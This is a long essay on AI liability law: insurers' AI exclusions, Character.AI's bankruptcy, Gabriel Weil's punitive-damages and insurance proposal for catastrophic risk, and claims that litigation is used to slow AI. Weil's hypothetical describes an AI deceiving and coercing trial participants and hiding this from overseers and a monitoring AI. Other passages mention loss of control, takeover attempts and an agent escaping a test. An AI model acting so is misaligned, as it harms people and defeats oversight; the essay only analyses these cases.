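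Ball's example of a bad verdict is the one won by Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a hose broke and soaked him in Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals reduced to about $21 million. Bayer has since paid more than $10 billion over similar claims. Ball says there is almost no evidence that such an exposure causes cancer, and cites American, European and World Health Organization assessments. He does not mention that the WHO's cancer agency classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The scientific dispute makes the verdict look less absurd than he suggests, but it shows how hard it is for a jury to judge causation.

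Ball offers few other figures. He concedes that nobody can say how many lives the expanded liability system saved. He also suggests, without trying to test the claim, that it may have contributed to most of America's economic disappointments since 1971. He is more convincing about vaccines, where prices and manufacturers' decisions are on record.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Ball, 2025) argues that America's most innovative industries are often those with some protection from lawsuits, such as internet services, commercial rocket launches and Covid vaccines. Software has had a similar advantage, because its makers disclaim liability in the terms customers accept and because it rarely injures anyone physically. Ball expects AI to lose that advantage even if legislators do nothing. The pattern suggests that legal protection helps industries innovate, but cars and smartphones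 spread quickly without it, and Congress tends to protect industries it already considers important.

Ball would like business customers and AI companies to divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. A developer might agree to cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist but much less for a hospital. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims. A reader objected that the hardest cases involve strangers who have no contract with anyone. Ball suggests that the contracts could compensate third parties, but a stranger would be relying on two companies to negotiate on their behalf.

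### Insurers' AI exclusions

Insurance is meant to replace unpredictable damages awards with regular premiums, but AI coverage is in short supply. Insurers quoted in a Wall Street Journal story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, said the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, enough for five of the $10 million claims in the chatbot example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

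Ordinary business policies are also becoming less reliable as cover for AI claims. In January 2026 an organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers released three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and claims such as defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI (National Law Review, *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*).

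It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, but the records do not show how many customers are affected. In July, Jergler's sources expected to learn more as policies came up for renewal. AIG and Chubb can use the standard exclusions but might choose not to. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and says it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

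Cyber insurers have moved in the other direction and often state that they cover AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that the limits can be low, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also cites an executive at the broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses do not burn on the same day, whereas a fault in a popular model can affect every customer at once.

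Insurance exclusions probably slow the use of AI more than its development. Anthropic or Google can pay a $10 million award without insurance, but the same award might bankrupt a clinic, so a clinic that can't insure an AI note-taker may decide not to buy one. If enough customers did the same, developers would earn less and have less to invest. So far this has not visibly happened. Insurers can also make products safer, since some test a model before agreeing to cover it.

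### Character's bankruptcy

Character is the first well-known chatbot company to go bankrupt while facing lawsuits over injuries to its users. It filed for Chapter 11 in October 2026, about nine months after agreeing to settle with five families. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets as AI startup files for bankruptcy* (2026).

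Character.AI's accounts suggest that it would have been in serious trouble even without the lawsuits. It spent $56.1 million on computing alone from January to August 2026, about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* puts its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month and attributes them to computing and hiring AI specialists. Google had also rehired the company's founders in 2024.

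The lawsuits could still have hastened the end. The company presumably lost users when it barred teenagers from open-ended chats, and investors may have been reluctant to fund a business with an unknown legal bill. Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued the company in 2026, after the family settlements. The amount it paid the families is secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the loss came from litigation.

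Character.ai's product is likely to survive. The company said on 2 December that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s and that a judge must still approve the sales, with a hearing due on 7 December.

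Character's creditors, including any families with unsettled claims, may recover less than they are owed. The two sales would raise about $45 million in cash, and the company listed liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million. Disney has offered jobs to 66 of Character's employees. The bankruptcy will change who owns the models and employs the engineers, but both seem to be staying in the AI industry.

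### Whether liability favours large companies

Daniel Lyons and Andreessen Horowitz both argue that heavier liability would hurt start-ups more than the companies they compete with. Legal costs support their argument. Damages grow with the number of people a product injures, so a small company with a safe product should owe little, but legal fees are less proportionate. A $3 million defence is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would take nearly a third of a start-up's $10 million, even if the start-up won. One of Wentworth's readers similarly argued that the more liability matters, the more an established carmaker gains from having better lawyers than its rivals instead of better cars.

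Liability can also weigh more heavily on large, established companies. Plaintiffs prefer defendants who can pay, as Ball complains, so large companies attract suits that a poor one would escape. Older companies also face claims over past sales. When Cessna stopped making small planes, it was still liable for thousands it had sold decades earlier, while a new manufacturer had no such liability. OpenAI will likewise face claims over GPT-4o for years after withdrawing it, unlike a company founded in 2027.

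Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, found evidence that liability can increase the number of small companies. They examined hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, when workers and neighbours were beginning to sue over diseases that take years to appear. They estimated that efforts to avoid such claims increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%. Large firms were apparently leaving dangerous work to small ones that had little to lose in court. That would be bad for safety, but it contradicts the simple claim that liability drives small companies out.

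Liability probably affects consumer AI products differently from frontier models. A start-up that offers an AI companion or a medical app needs insurance and may not be able to get it. Frontier training already costs more than most start-ups can raise, so liability would do little to change who can attempt it. Google, which joined Character in settling the families' lawsuits, has since released a new generation of its own models.

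## Liability as a price on catastrophic risk

The damages that shrank the aircraft and vaccine industries were for past injuries, real or alleged. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want developers to be liable also for dangers that have not materialised. They want developers to bear the risk they impose on everyone else and to go ahead only when a model is worth that risk. They do not necessarily want frontier development to stop.

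Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has done the most to develop this idea. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected profit is $50 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. This exceeds the expected profit, but the company would still gain from taking the risk because it would bear only a tiny part of the loss. Weil wants the company to be as cautious "as I would be if I owned the world", which might mean waiting six months for better tools to examine the model.

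Weil, who used to advocate a carbon tax, thinks a tax would fit AI badly, although economists often recommend taxing activities that harm outsiders. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ enormously in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. Victims of AI can also often trace their injury to a particular system and so know whom to sue, which victims of climate change cannot do.

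### Why ordinary damages are not enough

Nobody can sue after human extinction, and smaller catastrophes can also cause more harm than any company could pay for. A pandemic that killed a million people, for example, would cause $10 trillion of harm at $10 million a life. Weil's understanding is that liability insurance tops out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about a thousand deaths at that value.

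A company bankrupted by a disaster would pay nothing more if the disaster were larger, which is why Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion in assets would buy the cheapest safety programme under strict liability. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. If so, developers would pay for only a small part of the risk they create, even if courts compensated every victim they could.

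### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes using cases of smaller harm to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still can. In one example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who sue.

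Each participant has suffered $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. But the company released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and it could not have been sure that the deception would be limited to a drug trial. If the jury finds that the release carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $2 billion. The jury would award that sum as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

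Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets out a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, meaning its probability multiplied by its size.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the company's conduct.
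- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of the same measure across all the compensable harms.

The formula is ambiguous about CT. Weil defines it as *expected* harm, but later says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. The two readings differ greatly when near misses are rare. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. The release also carries a 1% chance of a near miss that does $10 million of compensable harm and is closely linked to the larger danger.

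If CT is the expected harm, it is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. The victims' actual losses are 100 times that, so together they receive 100 times N, or $10 billion. If CT is the harm actually done, they receive only N, or $100 million. The company would then pay $100 million in one case out of a hundred, an average of $1 million for a risk valued at $100 million.

Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, and only the $10 billion award achieves this. His clinical trial example follows the other reading. A $2 billion award would cover the full risk only if an accident like the one in that example were certain to happen.

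### A price or a ban

On the reading that meets Weil's aim, the punitive damages for a near miss depend heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of the $10tn catastrophe | Expected harm | Punitive damages for one near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10m | $1bn |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100m | $10bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $100bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10bn | $1tn |

If a developer expects $5 billion in profit from the model, a 1 in 100,000 risk creates an expected liability of 2% of that profit, and the developer would release it. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected liability is twice the profit and the developer should cancel the release, so the rule acts almost as a ban. Experts' estimates of the danger of AI differ by far more than a factor of 100, so two people could both support Weil's rule while one expected it to add a modest cost and the other expected it to end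 frontier development.

However, the rule does not achieve its own aim at the higher estimates. A developer worth $50 billion cannot pay a $1 trillion award. It faces only a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, which is an expected cost of $500 million. It would still release the model and expect to keep most of its $5 billion profit.

### Requiring insurance

Weil would close this gap with compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to insure against that amount. The developer could release the model only if it found a policy it could afford, or if its investors put up the money instead. Because an insurer might have to pay for the harm, it would have a strong reason to examine the model before selling a policy.

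The insurance requirement would also help with developers that underestimate the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release models most eagerly are those that wrongly believe their models are safest. Liability does not deter a company that sees no risk, but an insurer is less likely to share its optimism.

At a 1 in 100,000 risk, the developer would need about $10 billion of cover, the largest policy Weil thinks is available, and the premium would be at least $100 million. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, nobody would sell the required policy, so the developer could not release the model. Insurers now offer much less cover for AI than for older risks, so even the $10 billion requirement might amount to a ban today. Weil would start with a low assumption about what insurers can cover and raise it as developers prove they can buy more. A developer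 that bought a $100 billion policy would owe only ordinary damages for harms below that amount.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by raising the cost of insuring against injury. This objection seems stronger for chatbots, whose users would pay for the insurance through higher prices, than for an agent that attacks strangers.

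In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes making the government the insurer. Developers of models above a certain size would pay it a fee for each training run, based on a regular survey of independent experts, insurers, agencies and the developers themselves. The government would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than other respondents had predicted. Under this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

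In the example, a surveyed risk of 1 in 100,000 would produce a fee of $100 million, without an accident or a trial. At 1 in 1,000 the fee would be $10 billion, which would stop the same projects that Weil's rule is meant to stop. A fee collected in advance deters even though the government could not pay for an extinction either. Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

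Weil concedes that estimating the catastrophic risk is very hard. He suggests that experts examine each route to disaster separately, asking whether the model could follow it and, if so, how likely that would be. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum for N. Experts for both sides would testify, and the jury would decide. Weil argues that jurors would know more than a regulator writing rules in advance, because they would have seen how the system failed. He also says their mistakes matter little if they are not biased in one direction.

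This is less reassuring when estimates differ by a factor of 100. Suppose half of juries accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000 and half accepted 1 in 1,000. The average award would be $505 billion, about fifty times what the optimistic juries would award, so the pessimistic ones would effectively set the price. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of danger signs, with damages growing exponentially with the number of signs present. Weil thinks it is arbitrary to weight every sign equally, and that many signs, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree.

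Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, to know whether a rule is worth its cost. That is true, but they can often use a rougher estimate. An official deciding whether to require a $5 million test only needs to know whether it would prevent more than $5 million of expected harm. A jury applying Weil's formula has to choose a specific number, and choosing one ten times higher makes the award ten times larger.

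American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, so a company that was merely careless, or liable without fault, usually would not owe them. The Supreme Court has also limited their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* it rejected an award of 145 times the victims' compensation, and the $10 billion award in the example is 1,000 times. In 2007 the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include the potential victims of a pandemic that never happened.

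Weil writes that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on unrealised risks, which slightly overstates the problem. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. Recklessness may also be easier to prove against an AI developer than Weil expects. Ramakrishnan thinks a company would invite punitive damages if it defended a dangerous release by saying it had no way to reduce the risk.

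Weil does not expect judges to drop the recklessness requirement for punitive damages. In 1998 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two prominent scholars of law and economics, argued that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt their rule. Many lawyers think punitive damages are meant to express society's disapproval, which makes little sense if the defendant did nothing outrageous. Weil puts more hope in legislatures. A state could drop the requirement by statute, which would give companies clear warning and might answer some of the Supreme Court's concerns about fairness.

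Even a well-designed statute might encourage the wrong precautions. A developer could train its agents to avoid accidents that lead to lawsuits without making them less willing to deceive people. Suppose this cut the chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.1% and left the catastrophic risk unchanged. If damages were based on expected harm, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the developer would save nothing on average as long as it could pay. If damages were based on the harm actually done, its expected bill would fall by 90%. If near misses stopped entirely, nobody would have a claim under either version.

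In a comment on his summary of the proposal, Weil agreed that companies might eliminate warning shots without doing much about the larger danger, and said the formula should therefore give heavy weight to how closely the warning shots are linked to that danger. He also points out that near misses need not happen often, because companies will take care as long as they expect to be sued. But his examples of near misses are systems that try and fail to take over or that do not mind being discovered, and a system competent enough to cause a catastrophe may also be competent enough to avoid getting caught beforehand.

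Trout adds that punitive damages would give companies an unclear signal. After a $10 billion award for a pandemic that never happened, a developer might not know which precaution would reduce the next award, and might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research.

Most of the current lawsuits would not qualify for the punitive damages Weil proposes. If a chatbot's bad advice about blood thinners leads to a stroke, the remedy is probably a better medical filter, which would do almost nothing to stop a model from escaping human control. The stroke therefore has almost no link to catastrophic risk and would justify almost no punitive damages. The family suicide cases are mostly similar, although a model trained to please its users above all else may have a more general fault. The attack on Hugging Face is much closer to what Weil has in mind, because OpenAI lost control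 of a model. But however alarming a loss of control is, nobody has grounds to sue if it injures no one.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in May 2024 that tort law could fill the gap until lawmakers passed serious regulation and supplement it afterwards. They gave reasons not to rely on it further, besides the problem of harms larger than a company's value. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because full liability seems unfair. Tort law develops slowly because most cases settle. Judges and juries need technical experts, many of whom have close ties to the companies. Still, they thought the industry would find it harder to influence the courts than a single agency.

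That August, Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece. His main argument is that liability does not require the government to know how to make AI safe, because a company that expects to pay for the risk it creates has a reason to look for new precautions itself. He thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level of ability could guarantee safety.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also disagree with Weil about the nuclear industry. The Price-Anderson Act caps the liability of nuclear plant operators and requires them to insure up to the cap, which leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Act as an example of how a legislature can change liability. Weil accepts that capped liability may suit nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe. He thinks a cap would be a mistake for AI, because developers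 most need a reason to prevent the largest losses.

Weil admits that liability has limits even with his changes. Victims may be unable to enforce an American judgment abroad, no company can fully protect its models from a hostile government's hackers, and nobody can put a figure on damage to an election. Liability also deals poorly with races between companies. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous product in response, no court would hold Meta responsible.

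The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Weil wants legislators to set the liability rules in advance, and van der Merwe and colleagues are open to compulsory insurance. Under Weil's insurance rule, an official would decide how much cover each model needs before anyone is hurt, and he calls the result "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. Requiring $1 trillion of cover would stop a model as surely as refusing it a licence. At lower amounts, insurers would decide whether the model could go ahead, and Weil trusts them to weigh the danger more than he trusts the government to make a yes-or-no decision.

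Ramakrishnan has since become more favourable to regulation. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that they were emerging, and that it would become "increasingly untenable" to treat liability and penalties as the main strategy. Weil's position has not changed, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk for that February in which he would defend liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance.

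Events since 2024 have supported parts of both arguments. The Hugging Face attack shows that AI systems can produce warning shots, as Weil's proposal requires. But no American legislature is known to have adopted the punitive damages he proposes, and without them liability can at most fill gaps, because ordinary damages do not put a price on catastrophic risk.

### Liability and candour

Regulators, insurers and juries all depend on what developers find out about their own models, but Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can discourage this research. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to press executives to tone down their public warnings, because the most candid companies create the most evidence against themselves. They also report the opposite view that a company could defend itself by showing that it spoke openly about the risks and worked to reduce them.

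Both sides in the Raines' case base arguments on OpenAI's safety testing. According to court papers that Ramakrishnan cites, the parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week before it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and points to a scorecard it published.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation protects responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good safety records can greatly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. They also cite a study of Japan before the Fukushima disaster, which found that the country's nuclear governance had encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

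Documentation probably helps a company that fixes the problems it finds and hurts one that finds a problem and releases the model anyway. Companies therefore have the most reason to avoid learning about dangers they cannot fix. In frontier AI, these may be the most important dangers, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, the jury would estimate the catastrophic risk from what the company knew, or should have known, when it released the model. In the example, an internal memo that put the risk at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 could add $990 billion to the award. Ignorance would not be a complete defence, because the jury would also consider what the company should have known. But it is much harder to prove what a test would have shown than to produce the results of a test the company ran.

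Liability can also encourage developers to choose a riskier kind of release. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, the logs may show that a criminal used it to plan a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, it has no such logs, and the victims may never prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would strengthen this incentive, because under negligence a jury could at least blame the company for choosing the riskier release without good reason.

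He also warns about companies that have already caused harm large enough to bankrupt them. A developer worth $8 billion that expects to lose a $10 billion case in three years has little left to lose. It might gamble on quickly releasing a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harmful incidents, disclose them, or hire independent investigators. Directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and record risks, and letting them use those records as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove developers' incentive to avoid learning about risks.

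Another approach is to make it safer for developers to report problems. Since 2005 a federal privilege, a rule that keeps certain information out of court, has protected the safety reports that American hospitals and doctors send to approved patient safety organisations, though not patients' ordinary medical records. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and aviation regulators generally do not use the reports to punish them. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence by citing repairs the defendant made after the accident. A similar law for AI could protect developers' reports of near misses to a government body, so that rivals could learn from them.

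A privilege that is too broad would hurt victims by keeping evidence from them. The woman who had a stroke after taking a chatbot's advice might need the company's test results to prove that managers knew the chatbot told people to quit heart drugs. A compromise, modeled on the hospital law, would privilege a developer's report and analysis but not its original test results and logs.

That compromise would work less well with Weil's formula, because a jury setting the award would most need the developer's analysis of how a failure could have become a catastrophe. Trout's survey partly avoids the conflict, since a developer could give the government its risk estimate without handing over the research behind it.

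## Liability as a deliberate strategy to stop AI development

Gabriel Weil told AXRP openly that he wants liability law to deter catastrophes. Lawsuits over everyday harms attract a different suspicion. The charge is that some people back these suits because they want the AI industry stopped, and present them as ordinary consumer protection. It combines three claims:

- **Motive:** backers of the suits want to halt AI development.
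- **Effect:** the suits would halt it, or at least slow it.
- **Concealment:** the backers hide their aim from courts, lawmakers or the public.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a campaigner who wants a halt might fund lawsuits that have no chance of causing one, while a bereaved parent who wants only compensation might win a ruling that slows every developer.

### Who makes the charge

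Few people make the whole charge under their own names. Critics of the AI safety movement usually make part of it, or a related complaint. In Techdirt's *2023*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes a "well-oiled" machine for spreading fear of extinction, and says effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has put half a billion dollars into it since 2014. She criticizes the calls for a moratorium and the lobbying behind them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, was talking about advocacy in general when he told Pluribus News that foundations such as the Omidyar Network fund many nonprofits to create "an echo chamber" hostile to the industry.

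Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call safety campaigners "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that American lawsuits freeze markets and delay better products. This argument is about the effects of lawsuits and does not depend on what the plaintiffs want.

Dean Ball's complaint about the AI safety community almost contradicts the charge that it uses liability for everyday harms to stop AI development. In an exchange with readers about *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he wrote that if the community had its way, there would be tort liability for catastrophic risks "and probably little else". He thought it found the risks that ordinary businesses face mostly uninteresting. If he is right, its members are unlikely to organise suits over bad medical advice. But Ball also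 predicted that lawyers would soon stretch the idea of a catastrophic harm to cover a huge range of normal activity. Liability could then burden the whole industry without anyone having planned it.

### Wentworth's litigation proposal

The clearest evidence for the charge comes from John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who argued that liability is not a ban. In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, which he published in 2023, Wentworth proposed an organisation that would search for people with claims against AI companies and give them lawyers. It would also look for good test cases and friendly courts. Alternatively, a donor could subsidise an existing law firm that agreed to concentrate on AI. He suggested three early suits, without much confidence in the details:

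- a class action for people harmed by hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up;
- a suit on behalf of a celebrity or politician against the company whose model had produced many deepfakes of them;
- a suit for organisations whose staff or contractors had used a language model to fake reports.

Wentworth's underlying concern was human extinction. He accepted that realistic liability would never make companies buy "extinction insurance", but he thought it would give them safety processes "with any actual teeth at all". He expected a lab whose model failed a safety test to hold some meetings, retrain the model until the warning disappeared, and release it anyway. He hoped that a company that had already paid in court for several such failures would build a process that could cancel a release, and that this process would still be in place when a much more dangerous model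 failed a test.

This supports the claim about motive, since Wentworth wanted to sue over deepfakes for reasons that had little to do with deepfakes. But his stated aim for the lawsuits was not a halt, as developers could keep training models and release any that passed. He discussed broader measures as separate projects, including new laws that might impose a moratorium and rules to make AI chips scarcer, though he was unsure about the chip rules.

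In the second and third suits, someone other than the developer had clearly misused the model, so the claims look weaker by ordinary standards. Wentworth guessed that these suits would still set stronger precedents than the first, which made them more valuable to his strategy. If the developer lost despite the misuse, companies would find it harder to blame users in future.

A reader objected on this ground. If AI never became more capable than it is today, the reader argued, making developers pay for faked reports would be like making Adobe pay when teenagers use Photoshop to forge driving licences, which would probably leave everyone with bad graphics software. The reader asked whether Wentworth thought these were good rules in themselves or was accepting bad ones to help prevent extinction. Wentworth replied that they were "just totally reasonable", because the maker of a product that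 does more good than harm can pay for the harm. That holds only if developers can collect most of the benefit, which they cannot do with free chatbots.

The reader's question is a good test for any liability proposal, and Wentworth's three suits get different results. Claims over hallucinations can pass, since the stroke victim would deserve to sue even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The result for the deepfake claim depends on which precaution the developer is expected to take. A developer can cheaply train its model to refuse fake videos of a famous senator, but it cannot recognise every private citizen. The claim over faked reports usually fails, because an employer can check its staff's work and a developer can't tell a fraudulent inspection report from an honest draft.

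Other readers doubted the strategy would make AI safer. One worried that companies would focus on avoiding lawsuits at the expense of avoiding danger. Wentworth answered that lawmakers could correct badly aimed liability rules more easily than they could persuade a company to adopt a process that blocks releases in the first place. The reader thought companies would by then be lobbying hard against extending liability to catastrophic harms. Wentworth was counting on public fear of AI to outweigh their lobbying.

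Another reader pointed out that suits over misused tools would do little about AI agents that cause trouble on their own. This is true of particular safeguards, since a filter that blocks fake videos of a senator won't stop an agent from breaking out of a test. Wentworth hoped that a company would learn to cancel releases, but it might just as easily learn which subjects its chatbot should avoid.

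### What campaigners for a halt say about liability

Wentworth was not the only person to consider using liability this way. After the European Commission proposed rules in 2022 that would make it easier to sue AI companies, a member of the effective altruism movement suggested a charity that would give legal help to the first victims of chatbots. The charity would help the victims, but the proposal also listed scaring away investors and new companies as a benefit.

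In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the training programme AI Safety Camp, asked for donations on Manifund, a website where people seek money for charitable projects. He wanted to restrict the growth of AI companies by supporting lawsuits over data copied without permission, negligent design and misuse of models, and pollution from computing hardware. Whereas Wentworth relied on damages, Ellen wanted injunctions because they need neither new laws nor international cooperation. He asked for $40,000 to pay himself for six months and listed further uses for $178,000, such as research for a European copyright case.

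A prospective funder asked why suing companies would cause less conflict than cooperating with them, and would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march. Another critic in the movement warned that nuisance suits would convince sympathetic lab employees that campaigners were acting in bad faith.

Some people want to use claims over everyday AI harms to slow AI development, but the organisations that campaign hardest for a halt give liability a small part in their plans. PauseAI (2024), an activist group, wants a treaty that would forbid training models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee their safety. It argues that no country will pause for long while its competitors continue. Under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", it proposes making developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. It gives the usual reason, that liability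 would give developers more incentive to make their models safe, but the heading shows that it also wants to slow development.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian MPs that liability "can be a useful tool" but would not remove the incentives to race towards superintelligence, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He also thought that rules for particular sectors would fit general-purpose AI badly, because the same model could help discover drugs, find software flaws and design dangerous biological compounds. He cautioned that he was speaking a little outside his field.

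ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, openly lobbies for laws against building superintelligence. It does not appear to have used lawsuits over everyday harms in that effort, though in 2024 it campaigned against deepfakes and wanted developers of the tools used to make them to share responsibility. A sceptic could fairly describe this as people with a larger worry taking up an everyday harm, but many people with no view on superintelligence also want laws against deepfakes.

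The accusation that liability is being used to stop AI development fits the Future of Life Institute best, because it has called for a pause and its product liability bill covers everyday injuries. The bill would stop a developer from arguing that its model "acted on its own", according to the institute's summary. That provision would make sense even if AI stopped improving, so a legislator could support it to help people injured by AI and still oppose a pause. In its summary of the ARCH Act, the institute says that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care.

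### Who brings the suits and who pays for them

Most of the people suing over chatbots are bereaved parents, injured users and state officials, but some of the organisations that help them have wider aims. Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* describes the cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google as strategic litigation that the center "helped launch" in the hope of setting precedents for how the law governs AI. Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families, says in *Ensuring AI Safety* that it wants products to be safe by design, subject to oversight and transparent to users. It holds that conduct that would be illegal for a person should not escape the law because software did it. Neither group's stated aims require the industry to close.

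Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) fits the charge more closely. It works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, and it follows everyday cases such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* for rulings it could use in its own work. It also files amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted to a court by outsiders to a case. According to a talk announcement from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, LASST is the first impact-litigation nonprofit for the safe development of AI, and its president, Tyler Whitmer, recently wrote a brief in one of the first suits about AI agents. LASST seems to be learning from the families' cases rather than organising them.

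Law firms that represent injured people have a financial motive. Edelson (2026) reports filing seven suits in April for victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Firms like this usually work on contingency, paying the costs of the case and taking a share of whatever the client wins. They have good reason to want a large award, but they would not normally want to put OpenAI out of business, because a closed company is unlikely to pay future awards.

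The same is true of litigation funders, investors who pay for other people's lawsuits in return for part of the proceeds. According to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Litigation Funder*, many of them held back from the social media cases because Section 230 might defeat the claims. An investor who wanted to damage Meta for its own sake would presumably have been less easily deterred. A marketing firm had been advertising for clients for the lawyers in those cases since 2021, and it also introduced lawyers to funders.

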